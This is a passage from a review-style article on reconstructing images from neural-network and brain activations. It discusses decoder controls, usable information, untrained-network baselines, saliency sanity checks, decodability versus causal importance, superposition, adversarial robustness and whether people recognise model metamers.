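With two categories and q = 1, the score is 75%. With 40 categories, it is almost 99%. A decoder may therefore score very high just by telling categories apart, such as giraffes and tennis. Using candidates from the same category is a much better test.

The test should also use different features from the ones that produced the picture. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe pictures made from decoded CLIP features that looked quite unlike the originals. In CLIP's own feature space, the pictures still matched the right image about 75% of the time, where chance was 50%, but their pixel correlation was close to chance. The example comes from *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2025), which Kamitani co-wrote and which critically reanalyses another group's 2024 study. Inversion by optimisation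 has the same problem because the search minimises the distance to the target activation. A small distance afterwards is therefore poor evidence that the picture resembles the original.

### Replies from researchers who build decoders

Developers of generative decoders have reported some of the same weaknesses. *Dynadiff* (2025) presents a diffusion decoder for fMRI and notes that it reconstructs unusual content, such as a photograph of scissors and pens, less accurately. But other work suggests that the criticism applies more to some decoders than others, and that better training can help.

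*Moving Beyond Diffusion* (2025) defends a decoder that starts from the brain features instead of random noise, and so gives much more consistent pictures. It argues that this consistency makes the picture a faithful reading of the brain signal rather than one of many interpretations. This isn't convincing, because a decoder that always returned (1, 0) in the two-pixel world would be perfectly consistent but wrong half the time.

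Tests on mental images are stronger evidence. *MIRAGE* (Kneeland, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) took decoders trained on viewed pictures and tested them on brain activity from people who were only imagining a picture. Some decoders did quite well and others failed, and the best on viewed pictures weren't necessarily the best on imagined ones. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) compared published results for five decoders from tests in which people matched reconstructions to the right image. Their accuracy was 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined pictures than for viewed ones. So at least some decoders extract information from a signal much weaker than the one they learned from, though the people imagining the pictures were mostly recalling ones they had studied beforehand.

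Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) offer the most constructive reply in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*. They removed every photograph containing a given concept, such as animals, from one person's training data, then tested the decoder on that person's responses to photographs containing it. They used an object detector to check whether the right object, such as a zebra, appeared in the reconstruction. They did this for twelve concepts and four people.

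Kim and colleagues also tried to remedy this by training a separate model to predict a person's brain responses from images, again without that person's responses to the missing concept. They used the model to generate artificial responses to photographs of the concept and added these to the decoder's training data. The table gives the share of objects that reappeared in the reconstructions.

| Decoder | Concept in training | Concept removed | Removed, with artificial responses added |
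|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 33.0% | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| MindEye2 | 44.3% | 9.6% | 28.8% |
| Brain-IT | 49.5% | 31.2% | 38.6% |

The first two decoders lost more than three quarters of their success, which supports Shirakawa and colleagues' argument. Yet MindEye2's score on the usual measure, which uses CLIP to pick the right image from two, fell only from 93.0% to 83.5%, so most of the failure didn't show up there. Brain-IT lost much less of its success, which shows that generative decoders don't have to fail this badly on a missing concept.

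The last column is good evidence that the brain responses contained the information all along. The test responses were real and didn't change, so the decoder must have learned to extract information from them that it had previously missed. However, the remedy puts the concept back into the decoder's training, so it doesn't show that the decoder can reconstruct something it has never encountered.

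### Controls for network decoders

The same checks work for decoders of neural networks, and they are easier to run because a researcher can compute the network's activations for any image exactly and as often as needed. These checks test what the decoder contributes. Testing whether training put the information into the network requires a separate comparison with an untrained encoder.

**Mismatched activations.** One control is to give the decoder the activation of a different photograph and score the result against the original. That score reflects what photographs have in common, so only the improvement with the correct activation counts. If both photographs show flamingos, an improvement also shows that the decoder received more than the category. Zhang and colleagues propose a within-category comparison for brain decoders. Shuffling each unit separately is a less fair control because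 it destroys the relationships between units. The decoder may then do badly just because the activation is unfamiliar, which would make the real result look better than it should.

**Missing categories.** One control is to train the decoder on images without birds, leave the encoder as it is, and then decode a flamingo. A good reconstruction rules out the possibility that the decoder identified a flamingo and produced a typical one. A bad reconstruction is harder to interpret, because the decoder may not have learned to decode such activations. Bordes and colleagues had this problem with street scenes, which they recovered by retraining their decoder. The control is also difficult with a pretrained generator, which was probably trained on images of flamingos. Shirakawa and colleagues warn that the training images may even include the test photographs, and suggest testing with new images that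 have never been online.

To test whether DETR or the decoder turned the green stop sign red in reconstructions from DETR's late stages, one could train a decoder on photographs in which every object has a random colour, so that it cannot learn that stop signs are usually red. If this decoder still reconstructed the sign as red, DETR itself would be encoding the typical colour. A muddy average colour would instead indicate that the red in the original reconstruction came from the decoder.

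Many generative decoders first predict a code and then pass it to a generator. We can test the generator alone by giving it the true latent, which is the code computed directly from the original photograph. If a cat's whiskers disappear even then, we can't infer from their absence in a reconstruction whether the activation encoded them. Shirakawa and colleagues found that, given the true features, iCNN produced pictures that closely resembled the original, while two diffusion pipelines got the subject right but not a close resemblance. Even perfect brain data wouldn't have helped those pipelines recover the image.

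Researchers should generate several pictures, with the number fixed in advance, and show all of them or a random sample. This prevents them from picking out a lucky match of the kind that shuffled brain data produced. The same applies to choosing which photographs, layers and training runs to show.

A decoder's capacity is the range of functions it can learn. If a small decoder misses a detail and a larger one recovers it for new photographs, the representation contained that detail. But a larger decoder can also learn a stronger prior, which can make its pictures look better without using more information from the representation. The improvement should therefore also appear in a test such as using the reconstruction to pick the original photograph from similar candidates.

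### What a decoder can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that makes the role of capacity precise. Let V be the set of decoders allowed, a the activation, and y whatever the decoder is to recover, such as an object's position. A decoder assigns a probability p(y) to the correct answer, and its loss is −log p(y), which is large when it confidently gives a wrong answer. Let H_V(y) be the lowest average loss that any decoder in V can achieve without the activation, and H_V(y | a) the lowest it can achieve with it. The usable information is the difference:

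I_V(a → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | a)

The subtraction removes whatever the decoder could have predicted from general knowledge of images, but not everything that the prior contributes. Grass has a recognisable texture and is usually green, so even a greyscale descriptor contains information the decoder can use to predict colour. Only a test that breaks this link, such as recolouring the lawn, shows whether the descriptor encodes the actual colour.

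A small example shows how the answer depends on V. Suppose a layer has two units, each either 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The left pixel is lit when exactly one unit is active, and the right pixel is lit otherwise. Without the activation, a decoder can do no better than give each pixel a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit. A linear decoder, which turns a weighted sum of the units into a probability, can't improve on that, so the usable information is zero. A decoder with one more layer can compute whether the units differ and predict the lit pixel correctly every time, so the usable information is 1 bit, although the activation is the same.

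Xu and colleagues compare this to an encrypted message. The message contains the sender's plans, but a reader without the computing power to decrypt it can't use them. Decryption makes the plans usable without adding anything to the message. This is compatible with Kamitani and Shirakawa, who argue that no processing of recorded data can add information about the target. A better decoder can extract more of what an activation contains, but anything beyond that must come from the decoder's prior or some other source.

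The right choice of decoder depends on the question. If the question is whether an activation contains some information, the decoder should be as capable as the data permit. If it is whether the rest of the network could easily use that information, the decoder should be about as simple as the next layer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear code can contain a lot of information but very little that a restricted decoder can use. The linear probe in Huang and Chang's counting experiment may have missed information for this reason.

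A very flexible decoder can memorise its training photographs, which makes the activation look more informative than it is. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error in estimating usable information from a finite set of examples. The limit grows with the flexibility of the decoders and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a decoder ten times as flexible by their measure would need about a hundred times as many examples for the same guarantee. Researchers should therefore score large decoders only on photographs not used in training.

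## Does a good reconstruction show what the network learned?

Even when controls have ruled out the decoder as the source of a detail, the activation might have contained that detail without any training. In experiments with VGG classifiers, untrained networks gave better reconstructions than trained ones.

### Better pictures from untrained networks

In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) used optimisation to invert a trained VGG19 and an untrained copy with the same layers but small random weights. Their method was much like Mahendran and Vedaldi's, but without a smoothness penalty or any other image prior.

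Reconstructions from all 16 convolutional layers of the untrained network were close to photographic, and those from the first two fully connected layers still showed rough contours. Reconstructions from the trained network were worse, especially in its deeper layers, and those from its last pooling layer rarely showed even contours. More computing time didn't help. For one deep layer, 100 steps on the untrained network gave a better reconstruction than 2,000 steps on the trained one, and doubling the trained network's limit to 4,000 steps made no difference.

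For each layer of the untrained network in turn, He and colleagues drew several sets of random weights and kept the set that best reconstructed a photograph of a monkey. But networks with unselected random weights also had lower errors than the trained one on another photograph, so the selection doesn't explain the result.

A failed search is weak evidence that information is missing, though, because the trained network may be harder to search. In *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by training a decoder for each of several layers of VGG16, once with the network's trained weights and once with random ones. On photographs the decoders had not seen, the random network again gave lower errors. The gap grew with depth, because the error rose steeply for the trained network and only slowly for the random one. However,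 they found very little difference at AlexNet's third convolutional layer, so the size of the effect depends on the architecture.

### Why random weights preserve so much

An untrained layer computes random weighted sums of its input, and different images nearly always give different sums. In VGG16, the third group of convolutional layers turns the 154,587 colour values of a 227 by 227 pixel image into 831,744 numbers, so a decoder has about five different sums for every value it has to recover.

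In the two-pixel world, suppose a unit starts with random weights of 0.7 and −0.4. The natural images (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce activations of 0.7 and −0.4, so a decoder can recover either one exactly. Training then changes both weights to 1, so that the unit computes total brightness. Both images now produce an activation of 1. The best a decoder can do is return their grey average, so learning the task has made the reconstruction worse.

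He and colleagues explain the VGG16 result in a similar way. Training for classification separates the activations of different categories and discards details that don't help to tell them apart. They add that the trained network may encode the remaining information in a form that is harder to decode. A higher error is consistent with both explanations. A more capable decoder could distinguish between them, because it would narrow the gap only if the information were still there.

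The evidence of learning is mostly in which details a trained network discards relative to a baseline. When Rombach and colleagues trained SqueezeNet to identify digits on random backgrounds, its activations gained information about the digit and lost information about the background. A single reconstruction error for the whole image would not have shown these changes separately.

### An autoencoder of the same shape

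Dosovitskiy and Brox compared AlexNet with an autoencoder. Its encoder had AlexNet's architecture, but they trained the weights together with the decoder's, solely to reproduce the photograph. The autoencoder's reconstructions from the last convolutional layer were almost perfect. Those from the fully connected layers were blurred, but much less so than AlexNet's. The two encoders have layers of the same size, so layer size can't explain the difference. Dosovitskiy and Brox take the difference as an estimate of how much image information AlexNet lost because it was trained to classify images rather than reconstruct them.

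*Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2020) uses this comparison to explain single decisions, in a method called ClaDec. A user sees the original image, its reconstruction from the classifier's activation, and its reconstruction from an autoencoder with the same architecture. If both reconstructions have the same fault, the architecture or the decoder may have caused it. Only faults missing from the autoencoder's reconstruction count as evidence about the classifier.

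They tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags. For handbags, neither reconstruction showed the fine texture, so nothing about the classifier can be inferred from its absence. But the autoencoder reproduced the bags' shades of grey and the classifier's decoder did not, which suggests that the classifier ignores the exact shade. The classifier also mislabelled a sandal. The reconstruction from the classifier's third-last layer had lost the gaps between the straps and looked like a sneaker, while the autoencoder's reconstruction still looked like a sandal. For a sandal that the classifier labelled correctly, the reconstruction from the same layer kept the gaps.

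This helps locate where the classifier went wrong, but the decoder's prior still affects the reconstruction. As with DETR's green stop sign, the layer might encode a sneaker, or it might have lost the information about the gaps, in which case the decoder filled in the most common kind of shoe.

Schneider and Vlachos also tested whether the classifier's reconstructions preserve what matters for the task. They trained one new classifier on those reconstructions and another on the autoencoder's. With reconstructions from the last layer, the first reached 89% and the second 83%, although the autoencoder's reconstructions were much closer to the originals.

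That last-layer advantage usually reversed in the extended version, *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022), which used larger classifiers and more datasets. With a ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 categories, the classifier's reconstructions gave 38.9% and the autoencoder's 50.8%. One layer earlier, the classifier's reconstructions were ahead, 60.2% to 53.2%. The claim is therefore better supported for intermediate layers, where the advantage was usually small but fairly consistent.

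### How much of the gap comes from training?

An untrained network shows the starting point for training, and an autoencoder shows roughly how well the architecture could preserve images if trained only to do that. Schneider and Vlachos use the example of an encoder that outputs a single number to explain how a classifier differs from an autoencoder. Their example can also include the untrained network if we use made-up figures.

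Suppose images differ in two independent properties, background brightness x₁ with a variance of 9 and object shape x₂ with a variance of 1, and the category depends only on shape. An autoencoder keeps x₁, because that removes the most error. A trained classifier keeps x₂. An untrained encoder might happen to compute (x₁ + x₂)/√2. The best linear decoder for each then has these average squared errors:

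| Encoder | Error in background | Error in shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Untrained | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Trained classifier | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The classifier has by far the worst total but is the only encoder that preserves the shape exactly. The untrained encoder also has a worse total than the autoencoder, so some of the gap between the classifier and the autoencoder existed before training.

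In a real network that share can be large. Schneider and Vlachos decoded a small VGG-style classifier at several stages of its training:

| Passes through the training data | Classifier's accuracy | Error of its reconstructions | Error of the autoencoder | Accuracy of a new classifier trained on its reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.45 | 3.33 | 85.0% |
| 1 | 50.6% | 6.42 | 3.30 | 88.0% |
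| 4 | 88.5% | 6.61 | 3.30 | 89.3% |
| 16 | 90.2% | 6.23 | 3.33 | 89.6% |
| 64 | 90.4% | 6.08 | 3.34 | 89.5% |

The gap between the classifier and the autoencoder was 2.11 before any training and 2.74 at the end. About three quarters of the final gap therefore existed because nobody had optimised the encoder for reconstruction. If AlexNet behaves similarly, Dosovitskiy and Brox's gap considerably overstates how much information training for classification removed. An untrained baseline is better for measuring that loss.

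The error also rose at first and then fell. Training seems to make a classifier preserve more of the image if we compare only the networks after 4 and 64 passes, but less if we compare them with the untrained network. The last column shows more about what the network learned. The untrained network's reconstructions were closer to the originals, but their categories were harder to tell apart.

### Pictures that hardly depend on the weights

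Some visualisation methods fail a more basic test, because their pictures stay nearly the same when random weights replace the network's trained ones. Guided backpropagation is the best-known example. Like ordinary backpropagation, it passes the gradient of one category's score back to the pixels, but it also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU. This produces a clean outline of the object, which looks like the evidence the network used.

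In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3 layer by layer, starting from the output. The pictures from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even though the network could no longer recognise anything. Plain gradients did change, as did the maps from GradCAM, a method that marks the regions important for a category. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as it did for a network trained on the correct labels. Its pictures looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

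Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed why guided backpropagation can reproduce an image even when the filters are random. When a layer of random filters wᵢ is applied to a small image patch y, a filter is active only if wᵢ · y is positive, so every active filter points at least slightly in the direction of y. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters using only positive coefficients. Their other components cancel on average, leaving a sum that points along y. For small filters, at most about a thousand are enough to copy the patch closely. The plain gradient uses both positive and negative coefficients, so the components along y cancel too and the picture is noise.

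In an untrained network, the attractive picture is approximately a copy of the input. The proof doesn't directly apply to trained weights, but Nie and colleagues found that in a trained VGG16, the guided picture of a cat stayed almost the same whichever category they chose.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much the randomisation test proves, because the outcome can depend on the task as well as the method. On tasks designed to remove confounding factors, guided backpropagation did as well as plain gradients. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be sensitive to the weights in other cases, but its failure shows that a picture can be convincing without depending on them.

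Guided backpropagation is supposed to show what mattered for a decision, and a network with random weights makes no meaningful decision. Feature inversion, by contrast, is supposed to show what an activation contains, and an activation in a VGG network with random weights contains most of the image. Inversion can therefore produce a good reconstruction from a network that has learned nothing, so the reconstruction is not evidence of learning.

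The randomisation check still works for decoders, but the researcher has to train a new decoder for the randomised network. The old decoder was not trained on that network's activations, so it would produce a bad picture, and the original picture would seem to depend on the network's training even if it didn't.

### Is recoverable information represented?

Training may put information into a network that has no effect on its output. Onoo and colleagues would still count that information as represented if a readout can recover it. Their main evidence is the recovery of images from VGG19 activations that noise had moved far from their original values. Lowering an activation's correlation with its original value to 0.3 takes independent noise with a standard deviation about three times the activation's own.

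Onoo and colleagues illustrate how this is possible with 100 artificial neurons, each of which responds most strongly to a different position along a line. Noise can change every response, but the overall pattern usually remains closest to the pattern for the correct position. Many different activations therefore lead back to the same input. They treat all these activations as representations of that input, and measure how far the set extends from the original activation.

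This set was larger for images that VGG19 classified correctly than for those it misclassified, particularly in later layers, which hints at a link with what the network learned. But the comparison used only eight images of each kind. Layers with more units also tended to have larger sets, and the number of units is set before training, so an untrained VGG19 would be a useful comparison here too.

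Causal theories of representation hold that an activation represents whatever produced it. Onoo and colleagues object that this makes misrepresentation impossible. If someone sees a rope and reports a snake, the brain activity represents a rope under a causal theory. Under Onoo and colleagues' definition, it represents a snake if the readout is the person's report. A third view holds that what an activation represents depends on its function for whatever part of the system uses it.

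The recoverability definition handles errors and dreams well, but it makes content depend on the choice of readout. A laboratory decoder might recover the rope from the same brain activity that led to the report of a snake. For someone auditing a network, the most important readout is the rest of that network. Recovering a photograph from a displaced VGG19 activation doesn't show that the later layers would still classify the photograph correctly. One could test this by passing the displaced activation through those layers and checking the output.

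### Does decodable content affect the answer?

If networks mostly used whatever a decoder can recover, the parts of an activation that give the best reconstructions should also matter most for the output. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal*, using two models that answer questions about photographs, Gemma-4-12B and InternVL3.5-8B. These models store a set of numbers for each part of the image and use them when answering. Zhou and colleagues chose questions about text in the photographs because the answers depend on particular places in the image.

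They divided each image into 16 regions and measured three things for each one:

- how well a trained decoder could recover its pixels from the stored numbers
- how much attention the model gave it while reading the question
- how much the probability of the correct answer fell when they hid its stored numbers from the model

The preregistered main analysis used 72 images that were not used to develop it. After adjusting for attention, texture and position, the correlation between a region's decodability and its effect on the answer was −0.01 for Gemma and −0.05 for InternVL, and neither differed reliably from zero. Attention correlated weakly but detectably with the effect, at 0.11 to 0.12, so the method could detect a relationship of about that size. The data make even a small positive correlation for decodability unlikely.

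Hiding many regions at once gave a similar result. When Zhou and colleagues hid half of Gemma's regions at random, the log-probability of the correct answer fell by 3.0 on average. It fell by 3.2 when they hid the most decodable regions, after the same adjustments, but by only 0.7 when they hid the regions with the least attention. With individual tokens instead of regions, hiding the most decodable half did somewhat less harm than hiding a random half.

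The experiment is limited because its decoder worked mainly on the first layer, before the model had processed the question, so it measured what information was available rather than what the model had selected. Hiding one region also misses information that other regions duplicate. Hiding the entire image lowered the log-probability by 8.1 in Gemma and 9.9 in InternVL, so the models did rely on the image as a whole. The experiment is strong evidence against using decodability to rank image regions by importance, but it doesn't show that the decodable content is useless.

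Other tests use linear probes, which read out a single property instead of a whole picture. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines small models that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes could read many facts about the puzzle from the models' internal states, but removing the directions that the probes used had about as little effect as removing random ones. Interventions on the whole state had much larger effects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a language model's activations into separate features and intervenes on those that a probe uses to tell truthful answers from deceptive ones. Many of these features seemed to reflect the model's behaviour without causing it.

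Barez and colleagues suggest reasons for such results. A probe may detect something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech, and a flexible probe can even fit noise. The same problems can affect an image decoder. Removing one direction can also leave the output unchanged because the network holds the same information elsewhere, so a null result doesn't rule out that the network uses that information.

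Information that can be decoded can also be causally important. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studies Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. Interventions along one direction had their largest effect at layer 5, where a probe restricted to that direction was perfectly accurate. But the probe was informative throughout layers 0 to 15, so it narrowed the search without identifying the layer that mattered most.

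### Pairing inversion with intervention

*From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* proposes combining reconstruction with intervention on the same internal features. The method inverts a group of features into a picture to show what they contain, and separately disables them in the original network to show what they do. It never feeds the picture back into the network as a test.

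In three bird classifiers, disabling the features that scored highest for the predicted category reduced the network's preference for that category more than disabling random features did. This held in all 48 combinations of model, layer and group size, which is good evidence that the score identifies features the network uses. But the experiment selected features by their scores, not by their pictures, so the result doesn't confirm that the pictures describe the features correctly.

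The same work includes an unusually clear example of information that is present but unused. In a vision transformer, the method produced a picture for each of the 49 image patches at the last stage tested, but setting any of those patches' activations to zero had no effect on the answer. This follows from the architecture, because the final classifier uses only the extra token, and nothing after that stage passes information from the patches to that token.

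Usually the later layers receive the information, but they may combine it in ways that cancel out. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, argues that this is how networks can keep a lot of information about the background while their answers depend mostly on the object. Suppose two units both respond to a change in the background with an activation of b, and the next layer gives them weights of 1 and −0.9. A decoder can read the background from either unit, but the background's net effect on the output is only 0.1b. Weakening the second unit's response by 10% nearly doubles that effect, to b − 0.81b = 0.19b, even though the unit carries background information.

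Shu tested this prediction by finding such opposing units on one set of images and weakening their response on another. As predicted, the background's influence rose in a vision transformer, and a similar test worked in two language models. In the vision transformer, weakening one group of 384 units increased the background's effect on the choice between one pair of categories and reduced it for another pair. Weakening a second group had the opposite effects. The changes were tiny, at most about 0.0004 in the difference between two category scores, so they support the mechanism without showing that it matters much for typical answers.

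Cancellation also makes it harder to test whether the network uses particular units. Disabling both units in the example would change the output by only 0.1b, so a researcher might conclude that the network ignores them, although each has a large effect on its own. Shu therefore uses inversion only to suggest which units to examine, and intervenes on separate groups to establish what they do.

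## When do learned features look like things people recognise?

A picture can correctly show what a network responds to and still mean nothing to the person looking at it. Whether the features look familiar depends heavily on how the network learned them. It also depends on the image prior and how researchers test viewers.

### Why a correct picture can be unreadable

A network may rely on patterns that people don't notice. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, took two unrelated photographs and adjusted the pixels of one until both produced nearly the same activations in the layer just before a network's category scores. The adjusted photograph looked almost unchanged. The pattern that made the activations match was too faint for a person to see, so an accurate picture of it would look like noise or nothing at all.

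A network can also be insensitive to differences that people care about. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* generates images whose CLIP activations closely match the activation of a chosen photograph. One of them shows a wolf whose body parts don't fit together properly. The diffusion model probably made the mistake, but it barely affected the CLIP activation, which may mean that CLIP encodes little about anatomy.

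A single unit can respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and car fronts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One likely cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. This works as long as few features occur at the same time.

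Suppose a layer has two units and represents three kinds of object. A cat produces the activation (1, 0), a car (0, 1) and a lamp (0.7, 0.7). The next layer can distinguish all three, although the first unit responds to both cats and lamps. Activation maximisation on that unit might well produce a blend of a cat and a lamp, which would accurately show what the unit responds to but be confusing to look at. The activations are ambiguous only if a faint cat and a faint car appear together, because they could produce the same activation as a lamp.

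A unit can also respond to several features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single on-off unit that has to predict which of four equally common features is present. If the unit switches on for one feature, the model predicts that feature correctly but has to split its probability equally among the other three when the unit is off, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If the unit switches on for two features, the model always splits its probability between two, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training will therefore favour the unit that responds to two features, even though nothing is in superposition.

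### Networks that resist small changes

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss L on the training photographs. Engstrom and colleagues studied adversarially robust networks, whose training instead minimises

average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is a photograph and y is its correct category. For each photograph, the procedure first searches for the change δ, within a size limit ε, that increases the loss the most. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered photograph. The limit ε is small enough that people would still see the same thing in the photograph.

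A made-up example shows why this should affect the pictures. Suppose an image has a visible brightness x and a faint pattern of strength p that nobody notices, and a unit computes x + 50p. To raise the activation by 1, a search can raise x by 1 or p by only 0.02. Gradient descent changes p fifty times as fast as x, so it reaches the target while the image still looks the same. Training the unit to resist changes of up to 0.1 in x or p pushes the weight on p towards zero, because such a change can shift the activation by 5 through p but only by 0.1 through x. Once the unit depends only on x, the search has to change the brightness, which people can see.

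Engstrom and colleagues tested this on two ResNet-50 networks, one standard and one robust. They used gradient descent to change a starting photograph so that its activations matched those of a different target photograph, with no smoothness penalty or other image prior. With the robust network, the result resembled the target whichever image they started from. With the standard network, it often still looked like the starting image. The robust network's results also resembled the target when it came from a category outside the training set or was a structured random pattern.

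Robust training changed the network's behaviour well beyond the range it covered, blocking larger shortcuts as well as the small ones it was designed to block. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by limiting how far the search could move from the starting image. In the standard network, the search could match the target's activation without moving far, but in the robust network it couldn't get close until the limit was much larger than ε.

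Maximising the activation of single units gave a similar contrast. In the robust network, different starting images led to the same recognisable pattern, which also appeared in the real photographs that activated the unit most. In the standard network, the results mostly looked meaningless.

Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness as a prior on the features a network learns. This has an advantage over using an image prior in the search for a reconstruction, which can add content that the network doesn't encode. If inverting a robust network without an image prior produces a picture of a dog, the dog must come from the activation and the weights. However, a robust network has learned different features from a standard one with the same architecture, so we can't infer from its pictures what the standard one learned.

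### A simple decoder is enough

Robust encoders keep their advantage with trained decoders. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) paired each encoder with a decoder that had the same layers in reverse order. They kept the decoder simple so that any improvement would come from the encoder.

For AlexNet's last convolutional layer, decoders trained on pixel error alone reached 17.6 dB with the standard encoder and 19.9 dB with the robust one. For a late layer of VGG-16, decoders trained with an added penalty on mismatched activations reached 18.4 and 21.1 dB. The standard encoders' squared errors were therefore roughly 1.7 to 1.9 times as large. LPIPS scores, which approximate human judgements of similarity, were also better for the robust encoders in most comparisons. The exception was AlexNet with an adversarial term in the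 decoder's training, where the standard encoder scored slightly better (0.547 against 0.567, lower being better).

Features that make images easier to reconstruct aren't necessarily more human-like. Untrained VGG networks gave He and colleagues better reconstructions than trained ones, even though no one would expect random weights to produce human-like features. The robust VGG-16 was also a less accurate classifier (48.7% against 65.0%), so it may simply have discarded less of the image. Engstrom and colleagues' distance test is more informative because it shows directly that images with similar representations in the robust network also tend to look alike.

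### Do people recognise a network's metamers?

Researchers had mostly relied on their own judgement of such pictures. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) measured whether other people could recognise them. It used model metamers, images whose activations match a natural image's at a chosen layer and therefore at all later layers. If the network discards only information that people ignore when they recognise objects, people should be able to name the object in the metamer.

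Feather and colleagues started each search from noise, used no image prior and ran it for 24,000 steps. They kept a metamer only if its activation matched the original's much better than chance, measured using a million random pairs of images, and if the network put both in the same category, so participants were not looking at failed searches. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. People in an earlier laboratory version classified natural photographs correctly 89% of the time, and the online participants did at least about as well.

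Metamers from the early layers generally looked like the original photographs, and people recognised them easily. Recognition fell in later layers and was close to chance in the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. This happened in all ten standard vision networks, including several that were among the best at predicting activity in the visual parts of the brain. Self-supervised networks did no better in their final layers, and neither did networks trained on restyled photographs to make them rely more on shape than on texture. The same decline occurred when people listened to metamers from two networks that recognise spoken words.

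These results seem to conflict with Mahendran and Vedaldi's recognisable pictures from AlexNet's deeper layers, but the smoothness penalty explains part of the difference. When Feather and colleagues added that penalty to their search, people recognised AlexNet's metamers more often, but still much less often than natural photographs. As in the earlier AlexNet tests, the penalty also tended to worsen the match to the target activations.

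Adversarial training helped more than the penalty did. People recognised the metamers of robust networks significantly more often, although those from late layers remained harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect.

### Robustness and recognisability are different

Feather and colleagues found that more robust networks do not necessarily have more human-like features. Across all their vision networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, mostly because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Within a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. The one that blurred its activations before shrinking them had much more recognisable metamers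 than the one whose first stage imitated the visual cortex.

A network can be robust without having recognisable metamers, because the two properties concern different sets of images. A robust network produces the same output for images that look the same to people. Recognisable metamers require the reverse, that images which produce the same response in the network also look alike to people. For example, a network could classify every imperceptibly altered image of a cat as a cat and also classify some patterns of static as cats.

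Other networks, like people, usually failed to recognise a standard network's late metamers. Many of the unreadable patterns therefore seem to be peculiar to one network rather than shared by all networks. The metamers of robust networks were easier for other networks to recognise, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. Recognition by other networks also predicted recognition by people quite well, so researchers could use it to screen new networks without testing people.

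People might also have peculiar invariances. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test for these in the same way, because nobody can run gradient descent through a human brain. *MAME* instead explores metamers using feedback from human viewers. Passing the metamer test alone doesn't show that a network has learned to recognise anything, because a network that merely copied its input would pass perfectly.

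### The prior changes the score

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, argue that earlier studies disagreed mainly because they used different priors. They inverted the same networks by searching for images whose activations matched those of an original photograph. They did this with no prior, with a prior that favours natural-looking images, and with a penalty on resemblance to the original. Their score is the share of inverted images that LPIPS, used in place of human judges, rated as more like the original than like the noise the search started from. The table gives averages over several versions of LPIPS, whose results often differed widely.

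| Network | No prior | Natural-image prior | Penalty on resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Robust ResNet-50, ImageNet | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| Standard ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| Robust ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 63% | 79% | 0% |
| Robust VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 41% | 1% |

Without a prior, the robust VGG16 looks no more human-like than a standard network, but with one it seems to have quite a lot in common with human vision. It was almost as robust as the ResNet-18, so its result without a prior is further evidence that robustness alone doesn't produce recognisable inversions.

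Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without a prior. A prior makes recognisable reconstructions easy to get, because the original photograph is itself a pre-image of its activation (an image that produces it), and a strong enough prior will push the search towards something similar. Penalising resemblance to the photograph shows whether very different images also produce the same activation. Neither approach shows what a typical pre-image looks like, and a search without a prior doesn't sample pre-images evenly either.

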